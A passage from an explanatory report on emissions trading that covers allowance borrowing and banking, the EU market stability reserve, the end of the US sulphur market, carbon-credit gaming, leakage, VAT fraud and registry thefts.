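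Regulators have rarely allowed large debts to build up, so there is little direct evidence on whether such debts lead governments to loosen caps. Governments also loosen caps for other reasons. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would slow the decline of the EU cap after 2030, and it cites high energy prices and industrial competitiveness, not borrowed allowances. Borrowing would probably add to this existing pressure, which is still a good reason to keep debts small and to require repayment before the next negotiation over the cap.

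### Harm that later cuts can't undo

Suppose a plant receives 60 allowances a year and borrows 40 from the next year's, so it emits 100 tons in the first year and 20 in the second. If the pollutant triggers asthma attacks, the lower emissions in the second year don't undo the attacks in the first.

This isn't always a reason to forbid borrowing. If each ton causes the same number of attacks whenever the plant emits it, borrowing leaves the two-year total of attacks the same as with 60 tons a year, and a repayment ratio above one would reduce it. But if a lake loses its fish once emissions exceed 90 tons in a year, no repayment ratio will make up for the loss, and the regulator needs a separate yearly limit, as it does with banking.

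Banking can also produce a year of heavy emissions, but only after the company has made cuts, and the regulator can count the saved allowances to see how large such a year could be. With borrowing, the heavy year comes before the cuts. For carbon dioxide, a delay of a year or two matters very little if repayment is certain, so the main concerns are default and lobbying.

### How European companies use next year's allowances

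The EU system has never had a general right to borrow, but its calendar allowed limited borrowing. Under the original rules, governments issued each year's free allowances by 28 February, and companies surrendered allowances for the previous year's emissions by 30 April. In the two months between, a company could use the new year's allowances to cover the previous year's emissions, as long as both years fell in the same trading period.

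A company could repeat this every year. Suppose a plant receives 100 allowances a year from 2005 to 2007 and emits 110 tonnes a year. It covers its 2005 emissions with ten allowances from 2006, and its 2006 emissions with twenty from 2007. It then has only 80 left for 2007 and is 30 short. It cannot use 2008 allowances, because the rules barred borrowing between periods. Borrowing has postponed all three years' shortfalls until the last deadline, when the plant has to buy 30 allowances at the market price. The same bar applied at the end of the second period, and Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006), in *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*, assumed that companies could not use allowances from after 2012 to cover earlier emissions.

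The commodities news service Czapp reported that many companies used current-year allowances in this way, and that some had to buy allowances when their free ones arrived late.

The EU has since moved the two dates to 30 June and 30 September, so the overlap is now three months long. Under the EU's validity rules, a company can use an allowance it receives in June 2026 for emissions from 2025, but it won't be able to use a 2031 allowance for emissions from 2030. Economists often leave out this overlap. Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel (2024), for example, studied recent EU reforms with a model that allows banking but not borrowing.

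### Limited borrowing elsewhere

Any programme with a yearly deadline lets companies emit first and find the allowances later, and a longer compliance period gives them more time to do so. According to a comparison by Stephen Holland and Michael Moore, reproduced by Hasegawa and Salant, the carbon markets in California and the northeastern states had three-year compliance periods, and companies could use allowances from later years within the same period. California reduced the risk of default by requiring companies to cover 30 percent of their emissions each year. The Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the US House of Representatives but never became law, would have let companies use the next year's allowances freely and borrow from two to five years ahead with interest. Germany's national system bars all borrowing, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*.

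Australia now permits explicit borrowing. Under the Clean Energy Regulator's *Borrowing adjustment application guideline* (2026), a site that exceeds its baseline can borrow up to 10 percent of that baseline from the following year. For loans from 2025–26 on, it repays 1.1 tonnes for each tonne borrowed, up from 1.02. In the regulator's example, a site with a baseline of 200,000 tonnes emits 220,000 and borrows the extra 20,000. Its next baseline would have been 195,000, but repaying 22,000 reduces that to 173,000. The site could borrow again, but only up to 17,300 tonnes, less than the 22,000 it had to repay, so it can't postpone the whole debt indefinitely.

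The regulator must also be satisfied that the site is likely to emit more than 100,000 tonnes in the following year. Below that level the baseline does not bind, so lowering it would recover nothing. This check addresses the risk that a site will close or shrink, but does not test whether its owner is solvent.

The new ratio makes borrowing much less attractive. A company with a 5 percent interest rate gains by borrowing a credit instead of buying one only if it expects the price to fall by more than about 4.5 percent over the year. Under the old ratio, it could gain even if the price rose by almost 3 percent. Even under the old ratio, only three facilities borrowed for 2023–24 and one for 2024–25. Many companies were saving credits instead. In 2024–25 the regulator issued 6.7 million credits for emissions below baselines, and companies surrendered only 2.6 million. Since most baselines fall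 by 4.9 percent a year, many companies probably expect credits to become more valuable.

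## Changing the rules while saved allowances are outstanding

A company that saves an allowance relies on the government to accept it years later. If the cap turns out to be too loose, the government will want to tighten it, but by then companies may have saved enough allowances to cover at least a year's emissions. After 2008 the EU dealt with such a surplus by holding back allowances it had not yet sold. American regulators tried to tighten the sulphur cap by making later allowances worth less than a ton each. A court rejected the plan, and the allowances that utilities had saved lost almost all their value.

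### How the European surplus built up

EU governments set their caps for 2008–2012 before the financial crisis, when they expected steady growth. Factories then cut production and needed fewer allowances. Companies could also surrender international credits, bought from projects that reduced emissions outside the EU, instead of allowances. Each credit let them save one more allowance, and unlike allowances from the first trading period, the saved ones could be used in the next period.

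The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) reports that companies had saved 1.75 billion allowances by the start of 2013. The system's emissions have averaged about 1.5 billion tonnes a year since then. Companies had used about 1.1 billion credits by 2012. Without them, and with the same emissions, they would have saved only about 650 million allowances. Companies used another 497 million credits for emissions between 2013 and 2020, after which the EU stopped accepting them. Allowances cost nearly €30 each in mid-2008 but less than €5 for much of 2013.

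This may not have needed a remedy. The cap still limited total emissions, and American utilities had also saved more than a year's allowances without any sign that they had saved far too many. If European companies had expected allowances to become scarce later, they could have bought cheap ones and held them, which would have raised the price. The low price suggests that they expected later cuts to be cheap, doubted that governments would keep the later caps, or didn't plan that far ahead. Holding back allowances corrects a mistake only in the last two cases. The Commission worried that a low price gives companies too little reason to invest in cleaner equipment, since a coal plant built when allowances are cheap can run for decades.

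### Postponed auctions

The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million allowances from 2014–2016 to 2019–2020, a measure known as back-loading. In theory, this should hardly affect the price. Companies held about 2.1 billion spare allowances at the end of 2013, so they could use some of these to cover the gap and replace them when the postponed auctions took place. A delay matters much only if it uses up the saved allowances or leads traders to expect further government action.

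Traders who expected more were right. In 2015 lawmakers decided to put the 900 million into a new reserve instead of selling them.

### The market stability reserve

The reserve began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, meaning those that companies have received or bought since 2008 and not yet used. The count determines how many allowances governments may auction over 12 months starting that September:

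| Allowances in circulation | Change to auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Withdraw 24 percent of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withdraw the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Less than 400 million | Release 100 million from the reserve |

The second row prevents a sudden jump in withdrawals. If the 24 percent rate applied from 833 million upwards, a single extra allowance could trigger the withdrawal of 200 million. At 1,096 million, both formulas give a withdrawal of about 263 million.

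The latest count is for the end of 2025, in millions:

| | |
|---|---|
| Saved from 2008–2012 | 1,749.5 |
| Issued free, 2013–2025 | 9,229.7 |
| Auctioned | 8,779.4 |
| Sold to fund clean-energy projects | 300.0 |
| Used by governments towards separate national targets | 37.0 |
| International credits | 497.2 |
| Emissions, 2013–2025 | −19,568.6 |
| Cancelled voluntarily | −0.7 |
| **In circulation** | **1,023.5** |

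This exceeds 833 million by 190.5 million, so governments will auction that many fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. The count for 2024 was 1,148 million, which led to a withdrawal of 24 percent, or 275.5 million. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) notes that this is the first time the surplus has fallen below the upper threshold of 1,096 million.

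The reserve works slowly. A surplus at the end of 2025 affects auctions until August 2027, and at 24 percent a year the reserve takes two and a half years to remove half of a surplus, even if nothing adds to it. Governments sometimes add to the surplus. The surplus counted for 2024 rose by about 3 percent, and Commerzbank's Barbara Lambrecht, quoted in FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025), attributed the rise mainly to extra allowances sold to pay for the EU's REPowerEU energy plan.

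All the withdrawn allowances come from auctions, so companies keep everything they have saved, and their savings gain value if the price rises. Governments lose the auction revenue. At €70 each, 190 million allowances would sell for about €13 billion, although higher prices for the allowances they still sell make up for some of that.

Originally the reserve could only delay emissions, because every allowance in it might return to the market. A 2018 reform changed this from 2023 onwards by cancelling any allowances in the reserve above a limit, which has been 400 million since 2024. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026) puts the number cancelled so far at 3.2 billion, roughly two years of emissions.

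The price rose from about €8 at the start of 2018 to about €25 at the end, before the reserve had withdrawn any allowances. It passed €100 in February 2023 and mostly stayed between €60 and €85 in 2025. Natural gas prices and stricter climate targets also pushed the price up, so the reserve doesn't explain the whole increase. But a rise in 2018 makes sense if companies could already see that allowances would be scarcer later.

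### The 2026 reform

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances, so that the reserve could hold more of them for a possible shortage after the mid-2030s. Parliament's environment committee wanted to keep cancellation but raise its threshold to 650 million allowances from March 2027 (MLex, *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve*, 2026). On 20 October negotiators agreed on 700 million, effective as soon as the change becomes law (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The national governments had already promised to accept that text.

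By 1 January 2027 the reserve should hold about 647 million allowances. The EU would cancel 247 million of them under the old limit, but none under the new one if it is in force by then. Another 127 million are due to enter the reserve by August 2027, which would take it past the new limit of 700 million, so cancellation would probably resume in 2028. The reform therefore saves 300 million allowances from cancellation, but only once. They could return to the market if the surplus ever falls below 400 million.

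That is small compared with 3.2 billion, but other proposals would also loosen the system. Besides slowing the decline of the cap, the Commission's July package would let companies keep free allowances for longer and use international credits again from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). Such credits supplied much of the original surplus. Euronews' *EU's 2040 climate target at risk as bloc waters down carbon market* (2026) reported in November that the EU was weakening the reform further.

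### Cuts that lower the total and cuts that raise it

Under a fixed cap, a government that closes a coal plant doesn't reduce total emissions, because other companies can use the allowances the plant no longer needs. Economists call this the waterbed effect. In *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (2018), Grischa Perino showed that the cancellation rule temporarily weakens this effect.

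If the plant closes now, some of its allowances stay unused and add to the number in circulation. The Commission then withdraws more from the auctions, and once the reserve is above its limit, it cancels the extra ones. When the 24 percent rate applies, the share of each additional unused allowance that the reserve has absorbed after n yearly withdrawals is

share absorbed = 1 − 0.76<sup>n</sup>

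This gives 24 percent after one year, 56 percent after three and 75 percent after five. The effect is stronger when the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, as it is now, because each additional allowance in circulation increases the next withdrawal by one allowance. The effect disappears when the surplus is below 833 million, because the Commission then withdraws nothing.

Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl pointed out in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (2021) that total emissions can rise when a government announces an emissions cut for the distant future. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper by then, so they save fewer and emit more now. This leaves fewer allowances in circulation, so the Commission withdraws and cancels fewer.

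Suppose a government closes plants that emit 10 million tonnes this year. The allowance price falls slightly, and other companies use 4 million of the freed allowances immediately and save the other 6 million. After three withdrawals of 24 percent each, the reserve has absorbed 3.4 million of the saved allowances, and if the EU cancels them, total emissions are 3.4 million tonnes lower. Now suppose the government only announces that it will close the plants in 2040, and companies respond by using 6 million more of their saved allowances this year. The reserve then absorbs 3.4 million fewer allowances, and total emissions are 3.4 million tonnes higher than if the government had made no announcement and left the plants open.

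Both papers can be right, because they deal with cuts made at different times. The rise in emissions depends on companies looking ahead a decade or more, and the low prices of 2013 raise some doubt that they do. A government can avoid the rise by cancelling allowances when it closes a plant, which EU law permits. Germany withheld 514,000 allowances from auction in this way for plants closed in 2023.

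### The end of the American sulphur market

By the late 1990s it was clear that fine particles from sulphur dioxide were killing people and that the sulphur cap should be tighter, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to change it. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed a bill that would have tightened the cap, but it died in committee in March 2005.

Two months later EPA tried the Clean Air Interstate Rule instead. It relied on the Clean Air Act's requirement that each state keep its emissions from spoiling the air in other states. The rule left the number of allowances unchanged but reduced the emissions that newer ones covered in much of the eastern United States. From 2010, an allowance with a vintage of 2009 or earlier would still cover a ton, one from 2010–2014 half a ton, and a later one 0.35 tons. Schmalensee and Stavins describe this as about three allowances per ton, which would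 have cut the cap by roughly two-thirds.

This treated savers very well. An allowance saved from 2005 would do the work of nearly three new ones in 2015, so utilities had good reason to buy old allowances and keep them. These are the prices that followed:

| Date | Price per allowance |
|---|---|
| 2004 auction | $273 |
| 2005 auction | $703 |
| Peak, 2005 | More than $1,200 |
| 2008 auction | $390 |
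| 11 July 2008, before the court ruling | $315 |
| 11 July 2008, after it | $115 |
| 2009 auction | $70 |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 |

The peak also had other causes. Track failures held up trains of low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, and Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged natural gas production, so some utilities burned dirtier coal and needed more allowances. Much of the fall came before the ruling, as coal and gas supplies recovered and EPA announced it would re-examine the rule.

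North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued in June 2006. The states argued that a power plant could buy allowances instead of cutting emissions and keep polluting the state next door, which the Clean Air Act forbids. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the whole rule. In December it let the rule stand until EPA wrote a new one, but by then it was clear that unlimited trading between states would end.

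EPA completed the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in July 2011. The rule gave each state its own cap and created new allowances, which could be traded across state lines only to a limited extent. Power plants still had to hold one old allowance for each ton they emitted, but the state caps forced emissions so low that there were far more old allowances than plants needed.

Nobody seems to have added up what savers lost. If the bank was still about as large as at the end of 2006, when it held 6.3 million allowances, the ruling wiped out some $1.3 billion of its value in a day. For utilities that had received their allowances free, part of this loss reversed a windfall from only a few years earlier. But a company that bought an allowance for $703 at the 2005 auction and kept it lost $702. A utility that spent $700 that year to cut an extra ton, as the programme was meant to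 encourage, also lost nearly all of its money. None of them could demand compensation, because Congress had declared that allowances were not property.

Emissions still fell, reaching 5.1 million tons by 2010, about half the 2005 level. Utilities had already installed scrubbers to prepare for the 2005 rule, and the court kept that rule in force while EPA wrote the next one. Without a rule like that in force, the price collapse would have been much more dangerous, because utilities would have had millions of saved allowances and almost no reason to keep them.

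### Progressive flow control

A regulator can also set the terms for using a large bank of allowances before it builds up. A group of north-eastern states did this in 1999, when they began trading allowances for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Their cap applied from May to September. They allowed banking but feared that companies would use their saved allowances in a hot summer, when electricity demand is high and smog is worst.

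Their answer was progressive flow control, which EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) describes in detail. If the total bank is more than 10 percent of one season's cap, companies can use only part of their saved allowances at full value in the following season. That part is

full-value share = 10 percent of the cap ÷ total bank

Only a share of saved allowances cover a full ton each, and the rest cover half a ton. In EPA's example, the cap is 300,000 tons and companies have saved 35,000 allowances. The full-value share is 10 percent of the cap divided by the number of saved allowances, which is 30,000 ÷ 35,000, or 86 percent. A company with 1,000 saved allowances can use 860 at one ton each and 140 at half a ton, which covers 930 tons in all. The states chose 10 percent by estimating how much extra coal, oil and gas their power stations might have to burn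 if nuclear plants shut down for part of a summer.

The bank grew every year, so the share usable at full value fell. The last column shows the emissions that the whole bank could have covered.

| Season | Saved allowances at the start | Full-value share | Allowances used at half value | Tons the bank could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,585 | 50 percent | 1,822 | 33,000 |
| 2001 | 60,589 | 36 percent | 9,874 | 41,000 |
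| 2002 | 78,746 | 27 percent | 14,809 | 50,000 |

Flow control therefore doesn't set a maximum on a season's emissions. Once the bank passes 10 percent of the cap, every two additional allowances still permit another ton. By the end of 2002 the bank held 94,163 allowances, enough to raise one season's emissions by about a quarter above the cap.

This never happened. Emissions stayed below the cap every season, but EPA found too many other influences on emissions to credit flow control. It also found that companies mostly incurred the penalty for reasons unrelated to smog. A larger programme was due to replace this one in 2003, and the states planned to retire all the old allowances. They would hand out about 25,000 new ones, mostly in exchange for saved allowances, but allowances from 1999 and some of those held in Pennsylvania and Maryland didn't qualify. About 90 percent of the allowances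 used at half value were in these excluded groups. Their owners used them because half a ton was better than nothing, and because this let them keep newer allowances that did qualify.

Only about 2,600 allowances remain to be explained. Saved allowances sold for $150 to $250 less than new ones, so a company with two of them could usually have sold both, bought one new allowance and kept several hundred dollars. The median transaction involved only six allowances, so many probably weren't worth a call to a broker. Factories produced about 6 percent of the emissions but surrendered about a quarter of the 2,600. Most of their owners had only one plant in the programme and little experience of trading, so a complicated rule was probably a bigger burden on them than on the big utilities.

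Flow control also applied over the wrong period, a whole season, when smog forms on particular hot days. A company could stay well within its seasonal allowances and still run its dirtiest plant at full power on the worst afternoon. A daily limit on certain plants would deal with that more directly.

Savers fared better when the successor programme was itself replaced. On 1 January 2009, the EPA moved that programme's banked allowances into the next one (EPA, 2015).

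### Other ways to deal with an oversized bank

An expiry date removes old allowances completely, but holders can use them before it arrives. In the north-eastern market, they used nearly all their 1999 allowances in time, and fewer than 600 were left to retire. When companies can use old allowances first and save new ones, an expiry date shrinks the bank only if they hold more expiring allowances than they have emissions to cover. If every allowance expires at the same time, as in the EU's first period, companies can't do this, and the price can fall to zero.

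When EPA designed the larger nitrogen oxides programme in 1997, it considered limiting how many allowances each company could hold. Such a limit caps the total bank, which flow control does not. But a company at its limit gains nothing from cutting emissions further unless it can find a buyer that is still below its own limit, and if most companies are at their limits, the allowance price collapses. EPA kept flow control because it preserved more of the incentive to cut emissions early.

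A price floor limits the supply of new allowances. The government refuses to sell at auction below, say, €30, so some allowances go unsold when demand is weak. California and the north-eastern carbon market both have a minimum auction price. A floor has an advantage over the European reserve because prices reflect what companies expect as well as what they hold. If a government announces a coal phase-out for 2040, today's price falls, and a floor can then reduce supply when the European formula would increase it. But the floor only delays emissions unless the unsold allowances stay off the market permanently. It also needs large auctions, so it would have done little in the Acid Rain Program, which auctioned only 2.8 percent of its allowances.

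Discounts, expiry dates and holding limits all penalize companies that saved allowances, whether they had a surplus because they built a scrubber, received too many allowances or closed a factory in a recession. A price floor or a reserve fed from auctions makes saved allowances more valuable, so it rewards all of these companies at the expense of governments and later buyers. This is also unfair, but it doesn't discourage companies from cutting emissions early.

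### What doubt does to saving

The two-year banking example shows how much the government's promise matters. That plant has 80 allowances in the first year and 40 in the second, and its marginal cost is $2 for each ton it cuts. Suppose its owner thinks there is a chance h that the government will cancel saved allowances before the second year. The owner then saves until

marginal cost in year one = (1 − h) × marginal cost in year two ÷ (1 + r)

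where the second-year cost is the one it would face if the government kept its promise. With no risk of cancellation and 5 percent interest, the plant saves 19 allowances. If the risk is one in five it saves about 15, and if it is one in two only 6. Above 65 percent it saves none and emits 80 tons in the first year instead of 61. The government may never cancel anything, but the early cuts are lost anyway.

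A government still can't promise never to correct a cap. Honouring every allowance from the EU's first period could have undone about half of the cuts planned for the second. Some corrections do much less damage than others. The Clean Air Interstate Rule and the European reserve both left saved allowances intact by reducing future supply instead. The American rule failed because EPA lacked the legal power to carry it out. Congress could have granted that power in 1990 by writing a procedure for tightening the cap into the law.

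The EU wrote its procedure down, and companies can calculate each year's withdrawal. But lawmakers changed the reserve's rules in 2018 and 2023 and agreed to change them again in 2026. The 2018 change raised the value of saved allowances, and the latest will probably lower it slightly. A company deciding whether to save an allowance for 2040 has to guess how the next few changes will affect its value.

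## How emissions markets have been gamed

Most of the surpluses and price crashes described so far came from bad forecasts or changes in the law. But people have also exploited weaknesses in emissions markets. Some sold credits for cuts that never happened, some moved emissions outside the capped area, and some made money from the registry or the market itself.

### Making a waste gas in order to destroy it

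A carbon credit lets someone outside the cap sell a one-tonne cut in emissions to a company inside it, which can then emit one tonne more. Total emissions stay the same only if the cut is real and wouldn't have happened without the payment. If one in ten of the 1.6 billion credits that European companies used up to 2020 wasn't real, emissions were about 160 million tonnes higher.

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued credits to projects in developing countries. According to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, 19 of the CDM's first 2,326 projects received over half of the first 430 million credits. These were factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas with 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, according to the Öko-Institut, a German research institute. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23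 therefore earned 11,700 credits.

The CDM's designers saw that factories might make extra HFC-23, a waste gas, to earn credits for destroying it, so they set two limits. A factory could earn credits for HFC-23 only up to 3 percent of its refrigerant output, or its own lowest past percentage if that was smaller. The output used in this calculation also couldn't exceed the most refrigerant the factory had made in any recent year.

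The advocacy group Carbon Market Watch asked the CDM to change these rules in *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010). It estimated the running cost of destroying the gas at about $0.08 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and proposed cutting the 3 percent limit to 0.2 percent. The table applies both limits to a hypothetical factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and sells credits at $10.

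| Credit limit | Actual waste gas | Credits | Income | Cost of destroying the gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 3 percent (300 tonnes) | 3.51 million | $35.1 million | $0.28 million |
| 3 percent | 1.1 percent (110 tonnes) | 1.29 million | $12.9 million | $0.10 million |
| 0.2 percent | 3 percent (300 tonnes) | 0.23 million | $2.3 million | $0.28 million |
| 0.2 percent | 1.1 percent (110 tonnes) | 0.23 million | $2.3 million | $0.10 million |

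Under the 3 percent limit, running the factory badly earns an extra $22 million a year. If the factory would otherwise have produced 1.1 percent, only 37 percent of its credits represent real cuts. Under the lower limit, it still makes money by destroying the gas but gains nothing by producing more of it. The credits could also be worth more than the refrigerant. At 3 percent, they are worth $3,510 per tonne of HCFC-22, which sold in China in 2008 for 8,000 to 15,000 yuan (roughly $1,200 to $2,200).

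The factories' own monitoring reports contained signs of gaming. Before the scheme, the percentage of waste gas had varied widely from year to year. Once credits were available, 11 of the 17 factories that had received any ran at or just above the percentage that earned the most. Two factories used up their yearly quota early, and while they could earn no more credits, both produced much less waste gas, with one getting down to 1.1 percent. Another factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its quota, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. An Indian producer's unsold stock of refrigerant grew tenfold between 2005 and 2010, according to DNA's *Are toxic gases being created just to earn carbon credits*, though weak demand could also explain that.

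The World Bank, which had contracted to buy about 130 million tonnes of credits from two of the Chinese projects, said there wasn't enough evidence of abuse. It was right that the sample was small, since only two factories provide the direct comparison. But it seems unlikely that so many factories would settle just above the most profitable percentage by chance. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* later reported the same drop in waste gas when factories couldn't earn credits.

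The limits also left some real cuts without credits. A factory that would have produced 4 percent anyway received no credits for destroying the last 1 percent. Across all the projects, such cuts could have made up for much of the false crediting. The case is therefore stronger evidence that factories respond to a badly written rule than that these credits substantially raised total emissions.

The CDM's board tightened the rule, but demand for credits then collapsed and most factories never used the new version. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

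### How many credits were real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. They included only studies that compared a project with something credible, such as similar land outside it or the same factory's earlier records. They then divided the cuts that each project had probably achieved by the credits it had received:

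share of credits that were real = share of the cut that needed the payment × actual cut ÷ credits issued

| Project type | Real credits | Main problem found |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68 percent | Factories made more waste gas |
| Preventing deforestation | 25 percent | Developers exaggerated how much forest would have disappeared |
| Destruction of SF<sub>6</sub>, another industrial gas | 16 percent | Factories made more waste gas |
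| Efficient cookstoves | 11 percent | Developers overstated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
| Wind power in China | None detected | Companies would probably have built the wind farms anyway |
| Forest management in the US | None detected | Owners enrolled forests that they were already logging lightly |

Altogether, 812 million of the 972 million credits probably did not represent real cuts. This can happen without anyone lying. For American forests, the rules often compared a forest with the regional average, so owners whose land already held more carbon than average could earn credits without changing anything, and they had the most reason to sign up.

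The overall figure of about 16 percent is uncertain. It covers only a fifth of credits issued, and Probst and colleagues counted a project type as zero when studies found no statistically significant effect, which doesn't prove there was none. Two research teams studied the same 26 deforestation projects, and one estimated that 10.5 percent of the credits were real, the other 18.5 percent. Still, even large errors would mean that most of these credits didn't represent real emissions cuts. The study also leaves out some problems, such as forests that later burn down.

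A regulator can limit the damage by accepting only projects that would clearly lose money without credits, and by setting baselines well below what they would probably have emitted otherwise. Both rules deny credit to some real cuts. The only complete protection for the cap is to refuse outside credits, as the EU has done since 2021.

### Moving emissions across the boundary

A cap covers only particular plants or a particular area, so emissions can move outside it, which economists call leakage. If a cement works inside the area closes and one outside makes the cement instead, recorded emissions fall but total emissions may not.

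Economists who looked for leakage in data on trade and foreign investment, mostly from before 2015, generally found no clear shift of European manufacturing abroad. But allowances were cheap for much of that time, and most factories got theirs free, so these findings are weak evidence about what a high price would do.

RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, covers a much smaller area. Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, report that it began with 390 participants and had 364 by the early 2000s. Some had moved out of the area, and others had cut their emissions so far that the programme no longer covered them. Few seem to have left to escape the cap.

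Electricity crosses boundaries more easily, because a company can change on paper where its power comes from. California's carbon market therefore counts emissions from imported electricity as well as from plants in the state. Utilities can still lower the recorded total by swapping contracts, which is called resource shuffling. Suppose a Californian utility buys a million megawatt-hours from a coal plant in Utah, and a Nevada utility buys the same amount from a dam in Oregon. If they swap contracts, California's recorded emissions fall by about a million tonnes, while the coal plant and the dam run as before.

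At the end of 2013, Southern California Edison sold its 739-megawatt share of the Four Corners coal plant in New Mexico to an Arizona utility, which kept those units running. If the units ran 80 percent of the time and emitted a tonne per megawatt-hour, Edison's share produced about 5 million tonnes a year, or 3 percent of California's cap for 2013. The sale probably moved fewer emissions than that outside the cap, because the buyer closed three older units at the same site and a separate Californian law already barred Edison from making long-term investments in coal.

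California prohibits resource shuffling, but its regulator listed more than a dozen kinds of deal that don't count. A strict ban is hard to enforce because utilities change suppliers for many reasons. One warning sign is imports that look cleaner while coal plants across the border burn as much coal as before. Bringing the neighbouring states under the same cap would solve the problem, but California can't do that on its own.

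### Tax fraud with allowances

The largest theft in the European market took money from taxpayers without affecting the cap on emissions. It exploited value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that sellers collect for the government. Suppose a trader buys 100,000 allowances from another EU country for €1.3 million, without paying VAT because the sale crosses a border. The trader sells them at home for €1.3 million plus 20 percent VAT, then disappears with the €260,000 in tax. The buyer reclaims that €260,000 from the tax office and sells the allowances abroad, and the cycle can start again.

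Criminals had committed this kind of tax fraud for years with mobile phones and computer chips. Allowances were better suited to it because they didn't have to be shipped and could be transferred in seconds. Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) put the lost tax at about €5 billion over 18 months and estimated that fraud accounted for up to 90 percent of trading in some countries. At €2.60 of tax per allowance, €5 billion would require about 1.9 billion sales, nearly the number of allowances the EU issued in a year. The fraudsters needed far fewer allowances than that because they could sell the same ones repeatedly.

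VAT fraud showed up as a jump in trading volume in late 2008 that emissions could not explain. Trading peaked in May 2009. On 8 and 9 June the main exchange, BlueNext in Paris, closed while France stopped charging VAT on allowances. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain also changed their tax rules, according to EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions*. But each country acted alone, and the fraud moved to Germany and Italy, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How major banks turned a blind eye to the theft of billions* (2019) describes.

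Europol (2010) reported more than 100 arrests that year. In December, Italian police raided about 150 companies, a few weeks after the country's power exchange halted carbon trading (Eurasia Review's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits*). One French gang took close to €400 million, according to Transparency International's *Carbon Tax Fraud in France*. Five former Deutsche Bank employees received suspended sentences for helping fraudsters in Germany, but a court later overturned one conviction.

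The lasting remedy was the reverse charge, under which the buyer reports the VAT to the tax office and the seller never handles it. The Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 06/2015 from the European Court of Auditors* (2015) discusses this measure and the decision to bring allowances under the EU's market abuse rules.

### Thefts from the registry

In November 2010 hackers took 1.6 million allowances, worth more than €20 million, from the Romanian account of the cement company Holcim. In January 2011 a bomb threat forced the Czech registry to evacuate its office. The next morning a trading company in Prague found that 475,000 allowances were missing from its account. Thieves also struck in Austria and Greece, and on 19 January the European Commission stopped transfers in every national registry. Some registries stayed closed for months.

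These thefts didn't raise emissions, because a stolen allowance still covers only one tonne. But they made buyers nervous, since a company could pay for an allowance in good faith and later learn it was stolen. Holcim asked the Commission to freeze its missing allowances and say who held them. The Commission refused, and Holcim sued and lost.

In a legal study, Nield and Pereira blame the thefts and the VAT fraud on weak regulation of the registries. Each country ran its own registry, and some let almost anyone open an account, protected by little more than a password. The EU has since moved all accounts to a single registry, where a second person has to approve transfers and many transfers take effect only after a delay. In 2015 the European Court of Auditors found that the new security measures had helped but that gaps remained, according to Carbon Pulse.

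### Holding back allowances to raise the price

A company with enough allowances can raise the price by selling fewer of them. The economist Robert Hahn worked out the theory in 1984, and Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, explains it. A dominant seller, unlike a small one, knows that each extra allowance it sells also lowers the price of all the others, so it stops selling when

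price − allowances sold × fall in price per extra allowance = marginal abatement cost

In the earlier example of trading between two plants, Plant A sold ten allowances at $80, and the two plants together spent $2,400 on cuts. Now suppose that Plant B is instead a group of small plants with the same combined costs, and that A can set the price. A sells only six allowances, which raises the price to $96. A ends up $80 better off and the small plants $128 worse off, so the same total cut in emissions costs $48 more.

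Hahn showed that this power disappears if the dominant company receives exactly as many allowances as it would use in a competitive market. In the example, A would receive 60 instead of 70. But a regulator would have to know A's costs to calculate that number.

Banking helps a dominant seller and hurts a dominant buyer. In one of Montero's examples, a large company that holds all the saved allowances sets an opening price 55 percent above the competitive level, and total costs rise by 28 percent. A large buyer that holds none can lower the opening price by only about 4 percent, because other holders expect the price to recover and would rather wait to sell.

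Four companies received 43 percent of the American sulphur allowances for 1995–99, so hoarding was a real possibility, but it doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Ellerman and Montero found that the bank was close to the size that would have minimised everyone's costs, whereas hoarding would have made it larger.

### The Los Angeles price spike of 2000

In RECLAIM, the best-documented case of suspected manipulation, the suspects were buyers who seemed to want a high price. The average price of a credit to emit one pound of nitrogen oxides in 2000 rose from $2.25 in 1999 to $21.11 during 2000.

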